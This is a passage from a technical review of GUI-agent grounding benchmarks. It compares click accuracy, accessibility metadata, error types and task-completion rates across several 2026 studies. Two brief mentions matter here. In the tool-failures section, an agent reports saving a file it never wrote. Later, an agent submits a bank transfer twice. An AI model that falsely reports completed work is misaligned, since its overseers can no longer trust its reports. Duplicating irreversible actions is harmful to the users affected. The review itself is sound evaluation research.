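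### Faults in the tools around the model

Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, looked for faults in the code that connects a model to the screen. They collected about 2,000 issue reports from 40 open-source agents for the web, desktops and phones, then narrowed them to 208 candidates through filtering and manual review. They confirmed 99 defects by examining the discussions and developers' fixes for closed issues, and by building 62 tasks from the open issues and running each 20 times. They then searched for each defect in the other 39 agents, and the failures they reproduced there brought the total to 335.

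They traced 88 of the 335 failures to observation and grounding tools. The averages they report imply that 39 of these involved matching an intended target to the wrong element or place, or rejecting a valid one. Some of the causes would be hard to guess from the model's answer alone:

- Clevrr-Computer always tells the model that the screen is 1920 by 1080, whatever its real size.
- Two parts of UI-TARS-desktop round differently, so 626.5 can become 627 in one and 626 in the other. A difference of one pixel matters only at the edge of a control.
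- UI-TARS-desktop also keeps a small, transparent status window on top of the desktop. In one case the model gave the position of a Send button, but this window was in the way and received the click.
- LaVague, a web agent, rejects a control whose centre is covered, even if the user could click another part of it.

Only some of the 88 cases are misplaced clicks. Another 35 involve evidence that did not exist, such as an agent that reported saving a file without writing one. In the remaining 14, the tools failed to pass on relevant information, including the presence of the status window that took the click.

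Shao and colleagues set out to find faults in these tools and counted where they occur, not how often users run into them. A fault shared by several applications counts several times. The 26% figure is therefore not the share of agents' errors that come from these tools. The study shows that a good answer from the model can fail before it reaches the screen, but not what share of the misses in a benchmark have this cause.

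### Near misses and wrong controls

Zhang and colleagues sorted misses by whether the click hit another control or the background, and by whether it was near the target. A click counts as near if it falls inside a rectangle centred on the target and three times as wide and high. For the Save button, that rectangle includes the centre of Cancel and the spot eight pixels below Save. It excludes the centre of "Save as type", so a click there counts as far even though it is only 38 pixels above the button's top edge.

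The ten models had 7 to 8 billion parameters each and made 161,640 predictions in total. A separate program, OmniParser-v2, identified the controls in each screenshot. For every model on every dataset, the most common type of miss was a click on a different control far from the target.

Clicks at random points would have hit another control much less often, typically 23% to 39% of the time. But controls are often crowded together, so a click that just misses its target is also more likely than a random click to hit another control. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the models chose the wrong controls.

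Agreement between models is better evidence that their errors are not independent. When at least two models missed, two or more clicked the same wrong control in 55% to 79% of cases. Independent errors would be more scattered, although several could land on the same large neighbouring button.

Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 4,292 examples that paired a target with a wrong control that another model had clicked, plus the same number of ordinary examples. The training improved the model's aim as well as its choice of control, in proportions that varied by benchmark. On ScreenSpot-Pro, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 66.0%. Most of that gain came from a drop in misses that didn't land on a wrong control, from about 11% to 4% of all answers, while clicks on wrong controls fell from 33.8% to 30.3%. On OSWorld-G, another grounding benchmark, fewer wrong-control clicks accounted for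 5.1 of the 6.9 points gained.

*GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 7 billion parameters on web pages and describes cases where they confused similar elements. In one, a model clicked the label "First Name" instead of the field below it. The paper also reports confusion between the formula bar in Google Sheets and the browser's search bar, both white rectangles near the top of the window. When pages were zoomed out to 70%, accuracy fell by 3 to 8 points, and models sometimes clicked whatever now occupied the target's old position. In other failures, the model named the right element in its reasoning but invented the coordinates. The paper gives no counts for these types of failure.

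A click's distance from its target doesn't reliably show why it missed. *MedSPOT*, the clinical benchmark, first sets aside misses it attributes to a bias towards the screen's edge or to confusion within a toolbar, then treats the remaining distant misses as failures to connect the instruction with the right element. But a wrong hundreds digit in a coordinate, or the wrong coordinate frame, can also send a click far from its target.

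### The same point for different instructions

Jahin and Parvez built GUI-Primitives, a set of 497 instruction pairs, to test whether models use the spatial part of an instruction. Both instructions in a pair refer to the same screenshot and landmark, but they have different relations and correct targets, as in "left of Cancel" and "right of Cancel". The seven relations also include above and below, nearest and farthest, position in a list, and whether one element contains another. Of the 994 instructions, 290 use real desktop screenshots and the rest use synthetic ones. In about half of the pairs, other words change too, such as the verb, so these pairs do not isolate the relation perfectly.

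A model that ignores the relation will give roughly the same point twice. Jahin and Parvez counted two answers as the same if they were within 10% of the screenshot's shorter side of each other. By this measure, Qwen2.5-VL-7B repeated itself in 37% of its paired failures, Claude Opus 4.7 in 25% and GPT-5 in 24%. The threshold is generous, because it is 108 pixels on a 1920 by 1080 screen, while the two candidates in a typical list question are only about 88 pixels apart.

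The figure for GPT-5 was 41% before the researchers corrected its coordinate frame. A software fault had shrunk the frame, which put the answers closer together, so more of them fell under the threshold and the model looked as if it was ignoring the instruction.

Across the 19 models, 60% to 92% of answers, depending on the relation, hit neither of the two candidate controls. Answers that did hit a candidate were right 82% to 90% of the time for left and right, above and below, nearest and farthest, and list position. For containment and for whether an element was partly hidden, they were no better than chance.

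Claude Opus 4.7 clicked one of the two candidates on 62 of the 185 instructions that passed human checks, and it chose the correct one 60 times. Jahin and Parvez conclude that models mostly understand the relations but fail to locate the candidates. That is plausible, but the 62 may be the easy cases. In 28% of the failures they examined for this model, it had clicked on or near the landmark. For "left of Cancel", that would mean clicking on or near Cancel. Such a click misses both candidates, but the model could easily have failed to apply the relation.

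Their looser measure of accuracy has a similar weakness. It accepts any click whose distance from the target's centre is at most twice the target's diagonal. On synthetic screens, seven representative models passed it 62% to 76% of the time, which Jahin and Parvez take as a sign of imprecise aim. But for the Save button the limit is about 170 pixels, and the centre of Cancel is only 92 pixels away, so a click there would also pass.

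Default answers are a more extreme form of repetition. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a general-purpose open model from Meta, answered (0, 0) on about 42% of the items (the paper's appendices put it at 46%) and on 25% of ScreenSpot-Pro. The output was a valid click command, so the software had not misread it. Because (0, 0) is on the screen, a check for off-screen points would not catch the error. Jahin and Parvez interpret (0, 0) as a fallback when the model cannot find the target. The repeated answer resembles the numbers that other models tend to produce when researchers scramble their position codes. Llama's accuracy was only 1.2%, so its errors may not be representative of models that can usually find a button.

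### When a miss is a grounding error and when it is a planning error

A model may click Cancel because it aimed at Save and missed or because it decided to cancel, and the click lands in the same place either way.

In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) use the model's written reasoning to tell grounding errors from planning errors. They count a failure as a grounding error only if the reasoning identifies the correct visible target and the model picks a suitable type of action, but the action misses. If the model wrote that it would click Save but clicked Cancel, that is a grounding error. If it wrote that it would click Cancel to finish the job, that is a planning error, which they call "cognitive failure". They have separate categories for misreading the screen and for failing to find an operation that isn't visible, such as a command in a closed menu.

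An AI judge applying these rules to GPT-5.4-mini found grounding errors in 27.5% of 316 OSWorld tasks and 70.0% of 50 browser tasks from the WebForge benchmark. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to the small, densely packed targets on web pages. On OSWorld, 82.6% of tasks had a cognitive failure and 67.1% involved a hidden operation that the model did not find. One task can have several labels, so perfect clicking would not have prevented all the failures in the 27.5%.

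The rule is sensible, but it works only when the model writes out its reasoning, and many grounding models output only coordinates. It also doesn't separate the model's faults from the software's. The judge's instructions count repeated clicks on the right control as a grounding error if nothing happens, which would include clicks on the Send button under the status window. Coordinates given in the wrong frame would also count as a grounding error, because the model identified the right target and the click missed.

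### Which errors a list of controls could remove

The Save example in the first section showed that a model that answers with an element ID cannot narrowly miss a control whose box is correct, but can still choose the wrong control. A complete and accurate list of the visible controls would also prevent invented coordinates, off-screen points and answers in the wrong coordinate frame. The software would still have to correctly convert the control's box into pointer positions, unless it could operate the control directly.

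A name may help the model identify an unfamiliar icon, but two controls can share a name, and a list of elements won't prevent the model from choosing the wrong action, such as pressing Cancel. A model that ignores the instruction can answer "1" every time, just as it can answer (0, 0) when asked for coordinates. A list does make some invalid answers easier to catch. Shao and colleagues describe a phone agent, AppAgent, that chose element 70 when only 66 existed, which produced an immediate error instead of a stray tap.

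Jahin and Parvez tested something close to this by drawing numbered marks on the two candidate controls and asking the models to answer with a number. Accuracy rose from 30% to 87% for GPT-5, from 22% to 57% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 10% to 52% for OS-Atlas-Base-7B and from 31% to 40% for Claude Opus 4.7.

These gains look larger than they are, because guessing between two marks would score 50%. Only GPT-5 scored much higher than that. Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower, although without marks it had chosen correctly in 60 of the 62 cases where it hit a candidate, so the question format may have hurt its score. For the two smaller models, the marks mostly removed the need to find the candidates, but choosing between them remained nearly as hard. A real list would also contain many more than two controls.

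Some targets have no useful entry in the list. Liu and colleagues give the examples of drawing canvases, remote desktops and image-only controls. For these targets, the agent may have to go back to coordinates, and any of the five errors can occur again.

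## What happened when the same models were given accessibility metadata?

Mu and colleagues tested models on steps from Word, Excel and PowerPoint, once with only a screenshot and once with accessibility metadata as well. With the metadata, four OpenAI models scored 19 to 36 percentage points higher. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, scored three points lower, and a version of it fine-tuned on these applications lost about half its accuracy. Their benchmark paper, GUI-360°, explains the gains better than the losses, and several of its claims do not match its own tables.

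### How the researchers collected the steps

Mu and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, started with about 78,000 questions about using the three programs. Nine in ten came from search engines, and the rest from websites and the programs' own help pages. A question such as "How to make text bold?" doesn't come with a document to work on, so the researchers prepared 66 template files (30 for Word, 30 for Excel and 6 for PowerPoint). A language model matched each question to a template and rewrote it as a concrete request, such as making the phrase "Hello World" bold. An automatic check then discarded about a quarter of the requests, mostly because they needed a second program, leaving 59,553.

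An agent called TrajAgent then attempted the tasks on Windows virtual machines. At each step it took a screenshot and queried UI Automation, the Windows accessibility interface, for the name, type and bounding box of every control it could act on. The agent's model received the plain screenshot, the list of controls and a copy of the screenshot marked with numbered boxes (Set-of-Mark). It could click, type, drag and scroll, or call functions that change the document directly, for instance to insert a table or set a cell's value.

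GPT-4o tried every task first and completed 11.6%. GPT-4.1 retried the failures and completed 16.4% of those, which brought the total to 26.1%. GPT-4.1 also judged which runs had succeeded. It broke each request into criteria and accepted only runs that met all of them. On a sample of 100 runs, it agreed with human annotators 86% of the time, so the accepted runs probably include some failures.

The researchers set aside a fifth of the accepted runs as the test set. It contains 3,439 runs with 26,284 steps: 10,597 in Word, 7,175 in Excel and 8,512 in PowerPoint. They built three tasks from these steps:

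- **Grounding.** The model receives a screenshot and the thought that TrajAgent wrote before acting, and answers with the location of the target.
- **Screen parsing.** The model receives a screenshot and lists every control it can find, with a name and a bounding box for each.
- **Action prediction.** The model receives the user's request and a screenshot, and chooses the next action itself.

Only action prediction has a version with metadata. The other two tasks show what the models could find without it.

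### What the models could find on their own

In the grounding task, the general-purpose models missed most of their targets even though the input already stated what to click.

| Model | Word | Excel | PowerPoint | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.2% | 5.1% | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.3% | 7.5% | 7.0% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 34.5% | 20.3% | 17.4% | 25.3% |
| o3 | 36.6% | 19.4% | 31.1% | 30.0% |
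| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.1% | 26.8% | 41.6% | 35.8% |
| GUI-Actor 7B | 54.8% | 45.8% | 62.7% | 54.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 7B | 63.5% | 58.6% | 64.2% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 84.1% | 79.2% | 82.8% | 82.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 7B, fine-tuned | 84.7% | 79.8% | 82.0% | 82.5% |

Models with greater general ability did not always click more accurately. GPT-5 was less accurate than the older o3, and both were less accurate than an open model with 7 billion parameters. Models trained specifically to operate interfaces, such as GUI-Actor and UI-TARS, were more accurate than all three.

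Fine-tuning on the benchmark's 79,487 training steps for grounding brought two models that had started 26 points apart to almost the same score, about 82%. That score probably overstates how accurately they would click in an unfamiliar program. Mu and colleagues split the data into training and test sets by run, not by template, and all the PowerPoint tasks used just six templates, so the fine-tuned models had almost certainly practised on nearly the same screens they were tested on.

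The OpenAI models' scores may understate how accurately they aim. The paper does not state what size of image the researchers sent or whether they converted the models' answers back to the original screenshot's coordinates. Jahin and Parvez had to convert most of GPT-5's answers on ScreenSpot-Pro before any of those answers could land on the target. The same problem would lower the scores less here if the images needed little shrinking, and at least some are small. One PowerPoint screenshot in the training data measures 1040 by 736 pixels. GPT-5's score is also in line with its average of 23.0% in *PointerBench* (2026), a test of fine-grained clicking on which the more recent Claude Fable 5 averages 83.2%.

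Screen parsing went even worse. To score it, Mu and colleagues compared each box that the model proposed with the boxes of the real controls, using the intersection over union:

IoU(*p*, *g*) = area(*p* ∩ *g*) / area(*p* ∪ *g*)

Here *p* is the proposed box and *g* is the true one. Identical boxes score 1, boxes that do not overlap score 0, and a pair counts as a match if it scores above 0.5. For the 80 by 28 pixel Save button from the earlier example, a box of the right size still matches when it is 8 pixels too low, with a score of 0.56, but not when it is 10 pixels too low, with a score of 0.47.

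Precision is the share of proposed boxes that match a real control, and recall is the share of real controls that the model found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best general-purpose model, o3, had an average F1 of 0.128 and found about 11% of the controls. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.019 and an average IoU of 0.229, with screens that had no match counted as 0. Since every match has an IoU above 0.5, GPT-4o must have failed to box any control correctly on more than half of the screens.

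A model with a low parsing score may still be able to find a particular control. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.015 on parsing but hit 36% of its grounding targets. Parsing is also a hard test because the model must write out hundreds of boxes in one answer. Still, the scores suggest how much the accessibility list adds. OmniParser-v2, a program built to extract controls from screenshots, had an F1 of 0.408 and found 22% of the controls in Excel.

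### The same steps with and without metadata

The metadata version of action prediction adds the list of controls and the numbered boxes, and replaces pixel coordinates with an element's ID and name, so the comparison measures the combined effect of these three changes.

The score is step accuracy, which requires the function *f*, its arguments *a* and the status flag *s* all to match the recorded action. With a hat for the model's answer and *N* steps in the test,

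step accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ 1{*f̂*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ and *â*ᵢ ≡ *a*ᵢ and *ŝ*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ}

The sign ≡ allows a click anywhere in the target's box but requires typed values and menu names to match exactly.

Each cell in the next table gives the score without metadata and then with it.

| | Word | Excel | PowerPoint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average controls per screen | 79 | 410 | 64 | 165 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% → 61.4% (doubtful) | 2.0% → 29.2% | 3.4% → 48.1% | 3.1% → 36.7% |
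| GPT-4.1 | 3.6% → 35.5% | 1.9% → 33.1% | 2.6% → 51.0% | 2.8% → 39.2% |
| o3 | 16.9% → 34.0% | 13.1% → 28.8% | 24.4% → 48.8% | 17.9% → 36.7% |
| GPT-5 | 9.1% → 31.7% | 6.2% → 26.4% | 10.3% → 48.2% | 8.6% → 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.7% → 15.6% | 12.8% → 3.6% | 25.1% → 22.5% | 17.5% → 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 49.1% → 31.7% | 45.1% → 7.4% | 56.5% → 35.0% | 50.1% → 25.8% |

o3 scored six times as high as GPT-4.1 when given only a screenshot. With metadata, all four OpenAI models scored between 35% and 39%, and GPT-4.1 scored highest. The metadata seems to have removed most of the advantage o3 had from placing clicks more accurately. Something other than misplaced clicks probably kept all four below 40%, such as choosing a different action from the recorded one.

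Poor aim explains only part of the lowest scores. About a quarter of the test steps are absent from the grounding task. Most of these are direct function calls, such as inserting a table, which need no screen position. A model that missed every target could still have scored about 25% by getting these steps right. GPT-4o scored 3.1%, so it must also have failed more than four fifths of them.

Those steps may be hard because a function call has to match the recorded arguments exactly. A problem with the prompt or with how the software read the answers could also have lowered scores generally, and the metadata version might have avoided it. Mu and colleagues break down errors only for the two Qwen models, so the paper doesn't show how much of GPT-4o's 34-point gain came from choosing a listed target instead of writing coordinates.

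The fine-tuned Qwen model had the highest score in the table, 50.1%, using screenshots alone. That was 11 points above GPT-4.1 with the full list. A developer who works with a few known applications and can collect training runs may gain more from fine-tuning on those applications than from the accessibility tree. However, the comparison favours the fine-tuned model, because it was trained on runs that the same agent produced on the same templates, so it also learned which actions the test would count as correct.

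### Where the small model lost accuracy

Excel was the worst case for both versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The original model lost 9 points there, almost three quarters of its score. The fine-tuned version lost 38 points and ended at 7.4%.

The most obvious possible cause is the length of the list. An Excel screen has about 410 controls, more than five times as many as a Word screen, presumably because the visible cells count as controls. If each entry took 20 tokens, the list for one Excel screen would take about 8,200 tokens, compared with roughly 1,300 for PowerPoint. Because the software draws a numbered box around every control, more controls also crowd the image. On a spreadsheet, the boxes and labels could hide much of what the cells contain.

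List length did not affect the larger models in the same way. GPT-4.1 gained 31 points in Excel and 32 in Word, and o3 and GPT-5 also gained only slightly less in Excel than in Word. These models could evidently use a list of 410 controls, although all of them did much better in PowerPoint, where the lists are shortest.

Length does not explain the small model's other losses. PowerPoint has fewer controls per screen than Word, yet both versions of the model lost more accuracy there. The fine-tuned version lost 22 points in PowerPoint with an average of only 64 controls per screen.

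The breakdown of the PowerPoint scores shows which part of the answer went wrong.

| PowerPoint | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: screenshot | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: with metadata | Fine-tuned: screenshot | Fine-tuned: with metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct function | 88.5% | 90.8% | 91.0% | 91.5% |
| Correct arguments | 25.2% | 22.6% | 56.7% | 35.2% |
| Correct status flag | 97.4% | 99.0% | 96.2% | 96.3% |

Both versions chose the right function and status flag about as often with metadata as without it, so almost all of the loss was in the arguments. For a click, this means the fine-tuned model still clicked when it should but chose the wrong element. The pattern was stronger in Excel, where the fine-tuned model with metadata chose the right function in 80.6% of steps and the right arguments in 7.5%.

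One possible reason is that the fine-tuned model had not been trained to give this kind of answer. Mu and colleagues describe their hardware and learning rates but do not state whether the fine-tuning examples included the metadata. If the examples contained only screenshots and coordinates, the metadata test required a different method from the one the model had just learned. Some of its training still carried over, since it scored 25.8% with metadata, compared with 14.2% for the original model. Fine-tuning a second copy on lists and element IDs would test this explanation, but the paper reports no such experiment.

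The paper suggests instead that the metadata already contains much of what fine-tuning teaches. That could explain why fine-tuning added 33 points without metadata and only 12 with it. It does not explain why metadata halved the fine-tuned model's score, since redundant information should leave the score roughly unchanged.

The original Qwen model had an additional problem in Excel. With metadata, it chose the right function in only 50.6% of steps, compared with 90.8% in PowerPoint, and the right status flag in 85.7%, compared with 99.0%. Neither choice requires finding a control in the list. The long input may have confused the model about the task as a whole, or led it to give answers that the scoring software could not read. Unreadable answers can be common with small models of this family. *Bel* (2026), which tests a way to improve such agents without training, reports that one widely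 used scoring script could read no action in 17% to 43% of answers from the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, depending on the test set.

The answer format may also have been stricter with metadata. A click on a large button can be many pixels off and still count. If the scoring software required an ID and a name to match exactly, a small copying error in a long name would fail a step even when the model had picked the right control. The paper requires an exact match for text arguments but does not specify how that rule applies to the ID and name.

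These figures are good evidence that adding the accessibility tree can make a small model perform worse, but only weak evidence of why, because the list, the marked image and the new answer format were all introduced at the same time.

### Claims that the tables do not support

According to the paper's text, metadata substantially reduces "Coord. OOB" errors. But the label covers out-of-bounds clicks in one version and wrong element choices in the other, so even if the count did fall, the comparison would be between two different kinds of error.

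The denominator of the Coord. OOB percentages is also unclear. In PowerPoint without metadata, the original Qwen model's figure is 96.2%, but its arguments were wrong in only 74.8% of steps, so the figure cannot be a share of all steps. It is most likely the share of argument errors that concerned a location or an element.

On that reading, the errors did not fall in PowerPoint.

| PowerPoint | Argument errors, share of all steps | Coord. OOB, as published | Coord. OOB, as a share of all steps |
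|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, screenshot | 74.8% | 96.2% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with metadata | 77.4% | 98.8% | 76% |
| Fine-tuned, screenshot | 43.3% | 82.8% | 36% |
| Fine-tuned, with metadata | 64.8% | 90.5% | 59% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. For the fine-tuned model, failures to identify the target rose by almost two thirds. The results for Word point in the same direction. Without metadata, the published Word figures are 66.6% for the original model and 61.4% for the fine-tuned one. With metadata, they are about 83% and 77%, inferred from the figures for Excel, PowerPoint and all three programs together.

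The error table covers only the two Qwen models, which did worse with the metadata, so it cannot support a claim about metadata in general. Metadata very likely reduced such errors for GPT-4o and GPT-5, because their scores could hardly have risen so far otherwise.

GPT-4o's score of 61.4% in Word with metadata is almost certainly a mistake. The other models' totals fit an average in which Word counts for about 44% and Excel and PowerPoint for 28% each. With those weights, GPT-4o's total of 36.7% requires a Word score of about 34%, close to the 32% to 35% of the other OpenAI models. A true score of 61.4% would have raised the total to about 49%. The text also quotes 36.7%, so the error is probably in the single cell and the overall comparison can stand. (Word contains only 40% of the listed test steps, so the researchers may have scored a slightly different set.)

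The text understates one improvement and overstates another. It says GPT-4.1 "nearly triples" its score with metadata, but the score rises fourteenfold, from 2.8% to 39.2%. It also says that fine-tuning cut errors by more than half, but argument errors fell by about 40% without metadata (from 82.4% to 49.7% of steps) and by about 14% with it (from 85.7% to 74.1%).

According to the abstract, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, also produced significant gains, but none of the result tables includes a model trained that way.

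### How far the gains would carry over to other software

The test is close to the best case for accessibility metadata. TrajAgent chose its targets from the same kind of list that the tested models later received, and the boxes that define a correct click come from the same accessibility interface. The correct target was therefore nearly always on the list. It might be missing on a drawing canvas or in a program with an incomplete accessibility tree, and these results don't show how a model would perform in those cases.

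The collection method strengthens this bias. If a task required a control that UI Automation did not report, TrajAgent was more likely to fail, and failed runs did not enter the test. About three quarters of the attempted tasks dropped out because neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.1 completed them. The choice of programs probably adds to the bias too, since Microsoft makes all three applications and the accessibility interface that describes them.

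A similar selection effect appears on Android phones. In *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) matched about 26,000 recorded actions to the controls they touched. Among tappable graphics without text, those used in the demonstrations were 9 percentage points more likely to have a description than the others on the screens visited. About 3.5 points of that gap came from the choice of control within a screen. A benchmark built from such recordings tests agents on targets that are easier to identify from metadata than the rest of the interface.

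GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a further advantage because they had produced the recorded actions themselves. Going by the completion rates, GPT-4o produced about 45% of the successful runs and GPT-4.1 the rest. In those runs, both models worked from a list and numbered boxes much like those in the metadata version of the test. They also gained the most, 34 and 36 points, compared with 26 for GPT-5 and 19 for o3.

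Familiarity with the format may have contributed to that, but the two models also started from the lowest scores and had the most room to improve. Their final scores are close to those of o3 and GPT-5, which produced none of the recorded actions but still gained a great deal. The metadata scores don't show that GPT-4.1 is a better office agent than GPT-5, because a model loses points for doing the job differently from GPT-4.1.

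With metadata, even GPT-4.1 matched fewer than two in five of the recorded actions, although it had produced over half of the runs itself and the researchers used settings meant to make its answers repeatable. The conditions differed, because TrajAgent had a separate planning component that first divided each task into smaller ones. But such a low match rate suggests that many of the steps counted as failures were reasonable alternatives.

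An agent asked to make "Hello World" bold could select the phrase by dragging across it or by calling the function that selects text. It could then click the Bold button or press Ctrl+B. All four combinations produce the same document, but only the one in TrajAgent's recorded run gets full credit. Metadata doesn't indicate which combination TrajAgent used, so step accuracy would stay well below 100% even if the model located every control correctly.

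Other benchmarks use the same name for a much looser measure. The script that calculates the "step success" scores in *Bel* ignores the name of the action and accepts any point whose distance from the reference point is within 14% of the screen. Under that rule, a click on Cancel would pass as a click on Save in the earlier dialog, because the centres of the two buttons are less than 5% of the screen's width apart. A model with a step score of 37% in GUI-360° may therefore be as capable as one with a step score of 60% elsewhere.

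The recorded action is also not always a good one. GPT-4.1 judged each run by whether it met the criteria for the whole request, so a run can pass despite a detour, such as opening the wrong menu and closing it again. The steps of that detour then become reference answers, and a model that goes straight to the right menu fails the step, even though it might finish the task sooner.

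## Does better grounding lead to more completed tasks?

Better grounding usually leads to more completed tasks, but the gains are smaller on whole tasks than on single steps. In GUI-360°, accessibility metadata raised the step accuracy of four OpenAI models by 19 to 36 percentage points. In the 2026 desktop tests that kept the answer format the same, adding the accessibility tree raised task success by at most 6 or 7 points. Some web tests show much larger gains, but in at least one of them the researchers changed more than the input.

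### How errors add up over a task

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the agent never repairs a mistake. It then completes a task of *n* steps with probability

*P* = *p*ⁿ

At 95% per step, that comes to about 36% over 20 steps.

An agent that checks the screen after each action can do better. If a click lands just below Save, the dialog stays open and the agent can click again. Let *q* be the probability that it notices a failed step and retries. The chance *s* that the step eventually succeeds is then *p* + (1 − *p*)*qs*, which works out to

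*s* = *p* / (1 − *q*(1 − *p*))

An agent that notices half of its misses would complete 59% of the 20-step tasks, and one that notices four in five would complete 81%. An agent can also avoid some clicks by pressing Enter or using a keyboard shortcut.

This assumes that a failed step does no harm. A click on Cancel closes the dialog, so the agent has to open it again, and some actions can't be undone. Shen and colleagues describe an agent that submitted the same bank transfer twice.

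Their benchmark, OS-Omni, also shows that the simple formula is a poor guide to recent agents. People need 67.5 steps on average to complete its tasks. At 95% per step and with no repairs, an agent would finish about 3% of tasks that long. Claude Opus 5.5 finished 67% from screenshots alone, which would take about 99.4% accuracy per step if it never repaired anything. (Agents may need more or fewer steps than people, so this is only a rough figure.)

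Weaker agents seldom recover. *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 275 data-science tasks on an Ubuntu desktop and found a recovery rate of 19% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3% for GPT-5-mini, under 2% for GPT-4o and zero for OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent. Raising the limit from 15 steps to 50 increased GPT-4o's success rate only from 24.5% to 25.8%. In a separate test, when GPT-4o was told to prefer the terminal, where it could type commands instead of clicking, its success rate went from 19.3% to 20.7%.

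Better aim also can't make up for choosing the wrong actions. If an agent chooses the right action 90% of the time and hits its target 95% of the time, it will complete about 4% of 20-step tasks. Perfect aim would raise that to 12%.

Rahman and colleagues' analysis of failures is consistent with this. They attribute 80% of GPT-4o's failures to grounding, even when the model had the accessibility tree. This category seems to include losing track of the desktop as well as missing a click. The share is 42% for GPT-5 and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which failed more often because of faulty code.

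### Long tasks and hard tasks

A task can be hard for reasons other than its length. In *WindowsWorld*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared tasks in one Windows application with tasks that span several, using groups of tasks that take about 11 steps each. The success rate was 46.2% for single-application tasks and 14.3% for the others. The groups are small, but the difference in step count can't explain a drop this large. In one failure, an agent tried to paste data from Excel into Word but pasted it back into Excel because the switch between windows had not worked.

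*EntWorld* (Mo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of enterprise web software, breaks down agents' scores by task length, but the figures are almost certainly shares of all tasks, not success rates within each group. The best agent scored 17.4% on tasks of under five steps, 16.0% on those of five to 15, and 23.5% on longer ones. These figures add up to 56.9%, the agent's overall score, and the same is true of two other agents in the table. Without knowing how many tasks each group contains, a reader can't tell whether longer tasks fail more often.

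*HEALTHADMINBENCH* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of the compounding argument. It tests agents on healthcare administration in simulated versions of a patient-record system, two insurers' portals and a fax portal. Its 135 tasks contain 1,698 subtasks, about 12.6 per task, such as copying a diagnosis code or attaching a document. An agent completes a task only if it gets every subtask right.

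With the accessibility tree and some written guidance, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 89.7% of subtasks and completed 51.9% of tasks. If failures were independent and every task had the average number of subtasks, it would have completed only about 25% of tasks. Part of the difference comes from variation in task length, since short tasks are easier to get entirely right. The rest suggests that a run that fails one subtask is more likely to fail others.

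Because of this clustering, an agent that passes more subtasks may complete fewer tasks. When Bedi and colleagues ran each model with its developer's own computer-use software, GPT-5.4 passed 82.8% of subtasks and completed 26.7% of tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed 78.4% of subtasks and completed 36.3% of tasks.

### OSWorld's comparison of four inputs

In 2024, Xie and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of inputs on whole desktop tasks. They gave models a screenshot, the accessibility tree, both, or a Set-of-Mark image, and counted how many of OSWorld's 369 tasks each model completed. The models answered in coordinates with the first three inputs, but could refer to a numbered box with Set-of-Mark.

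| Model | Screenshot | Tree alone | Both | Set-of-Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V (GPT-4 for the tree alone) | 5.3% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 11.4% | 11.2% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.4% | 4.8% | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini Pro Vision (Gemini Pro for the tree alone) | 5.8% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4% | – | 4.4% | 6.7% |

The accessibility tree more than doubled the scores of the two strongest models. Adding the screenshot to the tree did not improve the scores of GPT-4V or GPT-4o, which suggests that they got little from the image beyond what was in the text.

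Xie and colleagues also warned that extra input can mislead a model. Gemini Pro Vision did best with the plain screenshot and lost most of its score with Set-of-Mark's numbered boxes. GPT-4o gained from the accessibility tree but not from the boxes. The table is now mainly of historical interest. People completed about 72% of the tasks, while all of these agents failed nearly all of them, and some of the smaller differences in score amount to only a few tasks.

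### The comparisons from 2026

Four benchmarks from 2026 report task success by input. OS-Omni is not among them, because its published results use only screenshots.

| Benchmark | Software | Answer format | Model | Screenshot | Tree alone | Both | Set-of-Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSAgentBench (275 tasks) | Ubuntu desktop | Same | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.6% | – | 56.7% | – |
| | | | GPT-5 | 23.6% | – | 29.8% | – |
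| | | | GPT-4o | 19.3% | – | 24.5% | – |
| | | | GPT-5-mini | 15.2% | – | 19.0% | – |
| | | | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.5% | – | 20.8% | – |
| | | | OpenAI Computer-Using Agent | 8.1% | – | 6.6% | – |
| | | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.2% | – | 9.2% | – |
| WindowsWorld (181 tasks) | Windows desktop | Same | Gemini 3 Flash | 17.1% | – | 20.4% | 13.8% |
| | | | Gemini 3 Pro | 8.3% | – | 14.8% (doubtful) | 9.9% |
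| | | | GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | – | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| | | | Qwen3-VL-Plus | 0.6% | – | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| | | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | – | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| EntWorld (1,756 tasks) | Enterprise web | Unclear | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 10.7% | 27.2% | 22.3% | – |
| | | | Same model, fine-tuned | 15.3% | 33.2% | 48.2% | – |
| | | | Same model, fine-tuned with reinforcement learning | 15.6% | 35.2% | 53.7% | – |
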